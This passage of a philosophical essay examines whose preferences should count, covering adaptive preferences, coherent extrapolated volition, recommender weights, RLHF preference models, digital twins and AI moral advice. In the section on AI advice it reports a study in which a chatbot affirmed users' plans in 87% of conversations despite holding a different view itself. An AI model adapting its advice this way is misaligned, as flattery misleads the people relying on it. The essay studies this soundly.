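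An economist who accepts the theory knows that she should change one of these preferences, but not which one. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped develop the theory, had both preferences himself. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets and reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4. Someone equally careful might have reversed the other preference, or concluded that the theory is too demanding.

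Some mistakes are easy to identify. Infante and colleagues mention energy companies that sell the same product on different tariffs. A customer who pays more than necessary because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity. There is no such obvious standard for choosing between cake and fruit, or for valuing a mug that seems worth more once one owns it. Economists can follow Bernheim and Rangel and accept an incomplete ranking, but the cafeteria director still has to put something at the front, and she can't find out what by correcting Joe's errors.

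### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, thinks economists should tell individuals which arrangements it would be in their interest to agree to, instead of telling an imaginary planner what is good for people. He argues that people have an interest in having more opportunities, because they want to be able to get whatever they turn out to want. Joe can have this interest even if he has no stable preference between cake and fruit. It gives him a reason to welcome a wider choice at the same prices, wherever the director puts the cake. Sugden thinks of a person as taking responsibility for all her choices, including impulsive ones, and doesn't ask which of them reflect her real self.

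Sugden's proposal doesn't require finding preferences that may not exist, but it is less attractive when people want fewer opportunities. A gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry for a year. The opportunity to request this ban is useful to him only if he loses the opportunity to cancel it the next evening.

Opportunity also gives little guidance to someone who has to decide for another person. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors treating an unconscious patient who had earlier given inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor would fit a psychological model to the answers, replace the parts that represent bias with unbiased values, and act on the result. The critics have good reasons to doubt that the result is what the patient really wanted, but the doctor can't solve the problem by giving an unconscious patient more options.

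### Preferences that fit a bad life

Some preferences seem to need correcting even though they are sincere, stable and consistent. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because better options are out of reach. He contrasted them with the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Stoic might. Elster thought adaptive preferences should carry little weight in judging a society because people don't form them freely. Otherwise, a government could satisfy its citizens by keeping their expectations low.

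In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they seem not to have been angry about it, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker. Nussbaum believes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as the ability to be healthy, whether or not people ask for them.

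Brandt and Railton can explain why the women's later demands have more authority, since the women had learned what was possible. But information may not always be enough. Another woman Nussbaum describes, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln where men could move up to better-paid work and women could not. She knew this and accepted it. If a woman in her position believes that women deserve less, she may go on believing it however much she learns, and her ideal self would then endorse her low pay. A philosopher could require the ideal self to respect herself as an equal, but that would assume, independently of her preferences, that she deserves better. Enoch thinks idealizers secretly rely on this kind of independent standard.

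Nussbaum avoids this problem by stating her standard openly, but outsiders who apply it may misjudge other people's lives. People with paraplegia often rate their lives highly. An outsider could take this as resignation, when these people may have found out that their lives are good.

In a 2011 book on adaptive preferences, Serene Khader warns against assuming that people who accept deprivation can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may know she is hungry, but do it to feed her children or to keep the goodwill of a husband she can't afford to leave. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions and further reflection. She wants aid workers to treat that judgment as a suspicion to discuss with the people concerned,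 not as permission to overrule them.

Khader's last condition makes the suspicion partly testable. If the woman eats more once she has her own income, she was probably choosing the best of bad options and never wanted to go hungry. Sugden's proposal also works well here, because an income gives her new opportunities even if she hadn't thought to ask for one. If she could eat more and still chooses not to, anyone who thinks she should eat more will need a view of flourishing that doesn't depend on what she wants.

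### A machine that computes the ideal

Nobody can consult A+ or Lonnie-Plus, but in 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a very powerful AI could estimate what such selves would want and act on the result. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He hoped this would keep the AI's programmers from imposing their own moral opinions on everyone else.

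Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is there. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B should give him box B. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would do this for all of humanity, and would act only where it could predict what people would want and their extrapolated wishes agreed. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

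Fred's case, like that of the man with the petrol, is easy because he has a single clear goal and one false belief. Most people are more like Joe or Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that an AI couldn't tell from people's behaviour alone which of their habits express goals and which are errors. Yudkowsky expected it to study their minds as well, but it would still need a standard for what counts as an error. He proposed that it extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish it to, which leads to the circularity Carlsmith describes. The programmers would have to write the first version of the procedure themselves. If people's ideal selves depend on what they learn first, the programmers' decisions could influence the outcome for everyone. Billions of extrapolated people might also agree on so little that the AI would do hardly anything for them.

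Yudkowsky has since described his proposal as too ambitious for the first such AI. In the original version, he considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could veto it. Like Horne, he would then give the final say to someone who knows less than the ideal selves do. If the judge found the outcome horrifying, her veto might prevent either a disaster or something wonderful that she didn't yet understand. The AI could tell the judge that she would approve if she knew more, but the altruist could have said the same about the novel that would make her an egoist.

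## What predictive systems learn about people's preferences

Companies and researchers have built many systems that predict what people will do or say next. Nobody has built one that works out what people would want if they knew more, which is much harder to check. Some predictive systems choose what a person sees on her phone, and others answer questions in her place. They use different data, so they estimate different things that someone might call her preferences.

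### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

A recommender is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published its recommender's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains that the program filters out posts that are too old or unsafe, then predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to score the post.

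In the version that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. Suppose the recommender makes these predictions about Mara, and the other two weights stay the same:

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
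|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's political insult | 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.5% | 3% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The insult's first score is (13.5 × 0.02) + (1 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.33. With the new weight, the photo ranks first, although nothing about Mara has changed. The probabilities are forecasts of her behaviour, but the company decides how much each kind of behaviour should count.

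Recommenders also predict viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide to X's ranking, lists a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds would add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

A recommender of this kind estimates revealed preferences crudely. A furious reply counts in a post's favour as much as a friendly one, and every second a video plays counts in its favour, even if Mara just hasn't got round to stopping it. X's program also predicts negative feedback, which is closer to a statement of what the user wants.

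### Fitting scores to comparisons

Companies that make AI chatbots often ask people which answers they prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers. The company trains a preference model on their choices, then uses the model's scores to train the chatbot.

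Preference models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that someone picks A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Suppose 80 out of 100 people pick A over B (odds of 4 to 1), and 75 out of 100 pick B over C (odds of 3 to 1). Only differences between scores matter, so we can give C a score of 0. Then B's score is ln 3, about 1.10, and A's is ln 3 + ln 4, about 2.48. The formula predicts that people would pick A over C with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. In practice, a neural network learns to score answers from their text, so it can score answers that nobody has seen.

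The same formula appears in a more general theory of choice, which holds that people usually pick what is best by their own standards but make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when one option is much better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many human mistakes are systematic. For example, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices in the cold-water experiment would score the longer pain above the shorter one, because most of the students chose to repeat the longer one.

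A preference model trained on such comparisons estimates stated preferences, usually pooled from many people. If 80 people always want short answers and 20 always want long ones, the model learns the same scores as it would from 100 people who each want a short answer four times out of five. A chatbot trained to get the highest score would then give everyone short answers, which would suit each person in the second group most of the time but would never suit 20 people in the first.

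Real disagreements can be harder to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. 49% mentioned truthfulness, and no other value was mentioned by more than a quarter. But some meant that an AI should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and others that it should be willing to give unpopular views. People also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction they can't express by picking one of two AI answers. The written responses averaged only 40 words, and two researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify them, so the percentages are rough, but the responses are still good evidence that people who make the same choice may want different things.

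### Simulating a particular person

Other researchers try to predict a specific person's answers. They give a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a description of the person and instruct it to respond as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released in 2024 and since updated with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart.

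| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the group's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation in the table matched people's answers 92% as often as people matched their own answers. Always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure, so the 92% figure overstates how much the interview and survey answers helped. They closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. This is a large improvement, while demographic facts alone gave almost no improvement.

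The simulations sometimes found an answer in the interview and sometimes inferred it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that she has no supervisor at work. The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did in games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture what people say they value but not how they act when they have to give something up.

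#### Tests on new questions

Researchers often call such simulations "digital twins". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions about themselves. To test the twins, they invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. A total of 1,784 people took part.

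In the table below, accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers to a question have twins that also give higher answers. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
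|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model's answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all the accuracy comes from knowing how people generally answer. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins did a little better at telling people apart, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

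Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers to it. In all four data sets they used, including the one from Peng and colleagues, this method scored 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 higher than simulating the person with a language model. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because other people have to be asked the question first. But it shows that a simulation can score well without capturing much about the individual.

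Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's differences from the average are stable enough to predict, using people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of the question-specific part, while the simulations captured about a tenth.

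The tests differed, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' success. Park's participants had talked for two hours about subjects close to the survey questions, though the researchers removed questions that overlapped too much. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that simulations captured far more of the differences between people on ten questions about government policies than on 29 others, though those differences were about as consistent on both sets. Most likely, a simulation predicts someone well when it has information relevant to the question. Someone who describes her politics for two hours may reveal a lot about how she votes but almost nothing about which poster she would hang in her kitchen.

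A simulation that fails with individuals can still be useful for studying groups. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling simulated answers among the participants would not change the group's average. They found that digital twins, which are simulations of individual people, could reproduce average effects in experiments while giving little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests, with a few exceptions for particular models and traits. A company deciding what to sell may need only the average, but a simulation of one person is supposed to show how that person differs from it.

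At best, these simulations estimate stated preferences, because researchers check them against what people say. If Mara would say in a survey that she prefers novels to videos, an accurate simulation will give the same answer, and it will predict how she spends her evenings no better than she does.

### When engagement and benefit come apart

Recommenders already select what huge numbers of people see, while simulations are still mostly research tools. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's recommendations with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated whether they wanted to see more tweets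 like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 of a standard deviation lower. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger, especially about politics, and tweets that were hostile to the other side. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it.

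Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's stated preferences. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a company with more tweets might do better.

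The audit is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, though for most tweets the difference was small. It doesn't show that stated preferences should take priority. Someone who says she wants fewer tweets from her opponents may have thought carefully about how to spend her time, or she may just dislike disagreement.

#### Two ways to watch ten videos

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could make its users worse off even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

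In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of a video to her deliberate side while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that her deliberate side wants to see more.
- p is the probability that a video draws her impulsive side on to the next one, whether or not her deliberate side has had enough.

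Her deliberate side wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, and each costs her W because she could be doing something else. If she opens the app at all, then:

- Expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Mara v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. She watches five videos and gains 5. The company then tries two changes, which have these effects:

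| Change | q | p | Videos | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that keep her deliberate side interested for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double her viewing, but one doubles her benefit and the other reduces it to zero. A company that sees only how long she watches can't tell them apart. If the company makes the videos even harder to stop watching, her expected benefit falls below zero and, on reflection, she deletes the app. This could explain why some of a site's heaviest users suddenly quit.

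The model shows how engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the deliberate side's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say they take this perspective, and many people would agree with them about crisps. But Mara rates her enjoyment of the videos at 6.5, and a hedonist would count that enjoyment even when she hadn't meant to watch. The company would need to decide which side of her to believe before it could judge whether the last five videos were a waste.

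### Systems that change what they measure

So far, Mara's preferences have stayed the same while a system tried to estimate them. But the experiments on choice found that people come to like what they choose, and a recommender influences their options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a casual listener to a musician who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube's recommendations.

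As an invented example, suppose Anna picks a cooking video over a travel video 55% of the time, and Ben does so 45% of the time. A recommender finds each person's favourite and then shows them only that. Suppose also that each week of this increases how often they pick their favourite when offered both, closing a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100%. After one week, Anna's rate rises from 55% to 55 + (0.1 × 45) = 59.5%.

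| Weeks | Anna picks cooking | Ben picks cooking | Recommender predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 84% |

Anna and Ben began with almost the same tastes and now have very different ones. The recommender's predictions have become much more accurate, though it has learned nothing new about either of them since the first week. Its accuracy rose because their tastes moved towards its predictions. An engineer who looked only at the last column would think the system now understood its users better.

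The size of the effect depends entirely on the assumed drift of a tenth each week, and real people may get bored instead. The evidence on politics is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their opponents just after reading the ranked tweets. But they also cite a large 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months.

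Personal agents could create a tighter feedback loop. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that a user connects. If Mara's agent orders a brand of coffee because it predicts she will like it, and she drinks it without much thought, the order goes into her records as her purchase. A system that later learns from those records will treat its own prediction as evidence of her taste. The same could happen if she lets an agent send an email in a warmer or colder tone than she would have used.

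Some changes of this kind are good. A recommender may introduce someone to an opera she loves for the rest of her life. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that developers should pay attention to how a system changes people's preferences over time, and favour changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation. But the person who reflects has already changed. After ten weeks, Anna may sincerely approve of her love of cooking videos, much as the reader of Carlsmith's novel approves of having become an egoist. It would help to ask her beforehand too, and to tell her what the recommender is doing, but as with Mara's choice about having a child, she may not know in advance how much she will value the result.

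### Learning more than choices

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's values, have mostly treated those values as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide this approach into four claims:

1. People act more or less as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
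4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four. One of their main objections to the first is that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, which a single score leaves out. The woman who can't rank her two job offers, for example, has no score for either until she decides how much her reasons for each one matter. They accept that scores work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off. But they doubt that scores can guide an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life, because preferences change and depend on the situation.

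They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that fit its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good human assistant, for example, doesn't use her employer's weakness for gambling to keep him happy, even if all his past behaviour suggests he would welcome a tip on a horse. This is an attractive answer to the problem of the crisps because it gives a system a reason to hold back that doesn't have to come from the user's behaviour. But a good assistant still needs evidence of her employer's preferences. People may also disagree about what a good assistant would do, including whether she should mention the gambling or treat it as none of her business.

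In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fashions and social pressure. If a man puts his career before his friends, his choices look the same whether he loves the work or fears his father's disappointment. Economists who try to purify preferences of these influences have to bring in outside judgements about which choices count, as critics of this approach have also noticed. Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough either, because a slogan can mean almost anything.

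One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about and why, and how her values support one another. Such a model would limit what can count as a value, somewhat as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without specifying which values anyone should hold. If someone asked for help with his health, an assistant with such a model might learn that he wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life.

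Knowing why people want things would be useful, since the reasons often show what they would want in a new situation. But a grammar of values needs its own justification. Edelman and colleagues want to separate addictions and fads from what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay at the brick kiln might pass this test if she saw it as part of her responsibility to her family. An unusual person's passion might fail because most people wouldn't recognise it as legitimate. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the drawbacks of their approach, so nobody yet knows whether such models would predict or serve people better than preferences do.

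#### Asking people to reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a more modest idea on 30 people. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simple computer game in which characters gather apples from one another's orchards, and judged whether one character behaved respectfully. A language model asked each participant to comment on a few examples. It then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. A second language model used the conversation to predict the participant's judgements of new examples.

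Participants had very different ideas of respect. One cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone.

| Method of predicting a person's judgements | Respect in the apple game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
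| Language model with the person's comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| The same type of network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The conversation improved the predictions in both studies, although the second was very small and its result was only just significant. It helped most where people disagreed and the system had only a few examples. For the self-driving car, where people agreed more, a simple network trained on 30 judgements did much better without any conversation. None of the methods predicted more than 68% of the judgements about respect correctly, and random guessing would get about 50%.

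The conversation also led several participants to revise their definition of respect, after the language model suggested a feature they hadn't considered. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so some of the improvement may have come from their moving towards the model's suggestions, as Anna's tastes moved towards the recommender's.

If participants were reporting values they already had, then their adopting the machine's suggestions is a flaw in the measurement. But if Moran is right that people often make up their minds when someone asks what they want, it may be what a good conversation is supposed to do. A participant who had never thought about whether it is respectful to pick up litter in someone else's orchard might be glad of the question. So it matters whether she adopted the suggestion because she saw a reason for it or because the machine had made it, and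 we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

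## When a prediction should outweigh a person's own judgement

Suppose a system could predict how Mara will feel, what she will say and what she will conclude on reflection, all better than she can. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects people to give such systems the authority that they now give to their own feelings. He makes this argument in his book *Homo Deus* and restates it in an interview, Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*. It runs roughly as follows:

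1. Modern societies treat what individuals feel as the highest authority in politics, markets and ethics.
2. Feelings come from bodily processes that data can capture.
3. A system with enough data and computing power will know what people feel, and why, better than they do.
4. So authority will pass from people's feelings to such systems.

Existing simulations of individuals fall well short of what the third premise requires, but the argument has a gap even if all the premises are true. Its conclusion could be a forecast about whom people will obey or a claim about whom they should obey. Harari mostly seems to mean the forecast. He says there is a good chance that the algorithms' supreme authority will be "just a myth" that people believe. In Butler's terms, the systems would then have power without authority.

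The premises don't support the claim about whom people should obey. If feelings are the highest authority, a system that identifies a person's feelings more accurately than she does only provides better evidence of them. A king's secretary may know what the king wants before the king does, and officials would be wise to consult him, but the king still holds the authority. In other cases, even a perfect prediction is not enough. If a polling company predicted every vote correctly, the country would still have to hold the election, because votes count only when people cast them. How much a good prediction of Mara's mind can settle therefore depends on what gives her values their authority.

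### Forecasting how something will feel

If an evening is good because of how it feels, Mara needs the best available forecast of how it will feel, and that may not be her own. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him (*Pleasure by Proxy*, Harvard Magazine, 2010). The second group predicted more accurately. The result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Participants expected the opposite, and according to Time, people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how poor these were.

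Gilbert thinks the method, which Walsh and Ayton (2009) call "surrogation", works because people's reactions are much more alike than they think. He guesses that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent. He accepts that other people's reports are little help where reactions vary widely, as with favourite numbers. Even if his guess is right, most of the overlap would come from easy comparisons, such as a holiday and a broken leg. Mara's comparison is closer, because she rates the videos and the novel half a point apart. New parents' reactions also vary far more than reactions to a speed date.

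The speed-date experiment had only 25 participants, and both experiments tested brief experiences. But the results fit Ahn and colleagues' finding that the average of other people's answers predicts a person's answers better than a simulation of her does. A system could therefore improve Mara's forecasts by telling her how other people had felt, even if it knew little about her.

For a hedonist, such a forecast is strong evidence and can reasonably outweigh Mara's own guess, but it is still only evidence. If the system predicts 7 out of 10 and the evening feels like a 5, the evening was worth 5. A sensor on her wrist might detect stress she hasn't noticed, but researchers would have learned what its readings mean from people who said how they felt. So even a system that predicts Mara's feelings better than she does depends on people's reports of their current feelings.

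### Advice from something that may feel nothing

A system that feels nothing could still forecast feelings, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without having one. But if people perceive value through their emotions, as Tappolet thinks, it is harder to see how such a system could judge what is worth doing. Christian Terwiesch, who studies AI advice, asks in Knowledge at Wharton how a computer that has "never been alive" can relate to human struggle.

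A language model arguably relies on testimony, because it has learned from a huge number of descriptions by people who felt grief or shame. But if these people share a prejudice, the model has no feelings of its own to check that prejudice against.

People often rate AI moral advice highly when they don't know where it came from. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports that 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by the language model GPT-4 more highly than those by undergraduates. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a later model's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times's ethics advice column. Scientific American reports that 900 evaluators found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

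*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares ethical advice from GPT-4 with Appiah's. Because lay people might miss subtle mistakes in the advice, the study also included clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices overall. The experts preferred it in 55.5%, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to rule out an even split.

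Meincke and colleagues then tested whether 642 other people would accept advice from an AI. Of those who had not seen any advice, 72.6% preferred a human expert. Of those who read both answers, 53.2% preferred Appiah's when the answers were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. The fall may not reflect growing trust, because the first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone might find an AI's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. In four studies with 2,604 participants, the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found that even people who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

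These ratings show that readers found the advice good, which is weak evidence that it was right. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that writing style explains the high ratings in Aharoni and colleagues' study. Meincke and colleagues reduced that problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. But beliefs about the source also matter. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not one had. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes language models that favoured inaction even more than people do. The models were also biased towards answering either "yes" or "no", so their advice could depend on the wording of the question.

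An experiment with real money suggests another reason for caution. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but talking to it made no clear difference to how much they gave. On average they gave £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without talking to anyone, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

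The chatbot affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. People also thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative. So Mara might trust such an adviser partly because it repeats her own opinion, in which case it can do little to correct her.

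### Predicting an endorsement and giving one

For Korsgaard, a desire gives Mara a reason if she endorses it on reflection. A system might predict with near certainty that after an hour's thought she would endorse her desire to phone her sister. But she hasn't endorsed it yet, and the system can't do so for her, just as a bank clerk who knows she would sign a form can't sign it for her. The prediction could prompt her to think about the call, or help her see at once why she would reach that conclusion. But when she is deciding and not just observing herself, she needs a reason to phone, and a prediction that she will decide to phone doesn't give her one.

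Mara can also endorse relying on predictions. If she lets an agent choose her coffee because she doesn't care to think about it, its choices have her authority, as long as she knows roughly what she has delegated and can take it back. This works less well for a decision such as whether to forgive her sister, because Mara wouldn't have forgiven her if an agent sent the message and Mara never thought about it.

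Idealized preferences are different, because nobody forms them. If Railton is right, what is good for Mara depends on what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. The actual Mara can only guess at this, and a system could in principle guess better. So if idealized preferences have authority, prediction could be enough, which is the hope behind Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. In practice, nobody could check the prediction against the ideal Mara's answer, and different ways of idealizing her might give different answers.

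Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks that AI systems that have to apply human concepts in unfamiliar situations will need to do philosophy in a way that people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to be able to do this eventually, but worries more about whether they actually will, partly because ethical reasoning is so hard to evaluate. Mara might be unable to tell a system that had worked out what she would want on reflection from one that had only produced a persuasive answer.

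For Parfit, even a perfect forecast of Mara's idealized preferences would matter only if those preferences responded to her reasons. He could welcome an adviser that was good at recognising reasons, but Mara would still need grounds for believing that the adviser had this ability.

### Raz's test

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority should serve the people it directs. Its authority over someone is normally legitimate if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves what to do. The directives should be based on those reasons, and the person should follow the directives instead of weighing the same reasons again.

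Following someone else's prediction can work better than weighing the reasons oneself. Suppose a wine merchant correctly predicts whether a customer will like an unfamiliar bottle 80% of the time, and the customer herself does so 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 44% of bottles (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), and the merchant will be right on 32 of every 44 of those. If the customer tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will be right 70% of the time overall. If she always follows the merchant, she will be right 80% of the time. Raz still allows her to reject a clear mistake by the merchant, because she can spot it without weighing the reasons again, just as someone can see that whole numbers don't add up to a fraction without redoing the sum.

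Raz later added the condition that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. This condition is plausibly met when someone is choosing a wine, but less plausibly when she is choosing a husband, even if a system would choose better than she would.

X's recommender fails Raz's test because its ranking depends on weights the company chose for its own purposes. A program that recommends wine could pass if it had a good record with customers like Mara and nobody had paid for it to promote certain bottles. Even then, a forecast that she will like a wine isn't a directive to buy it. Raz's test also assumes we know which reasons apply to her, and hedonists and Kantians disagree about that. Harari's third premise is only about how well a system can identify her feelings, so it doesn't establish that the system meets either of Raz's conditions.

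### Deferring about right and wrong

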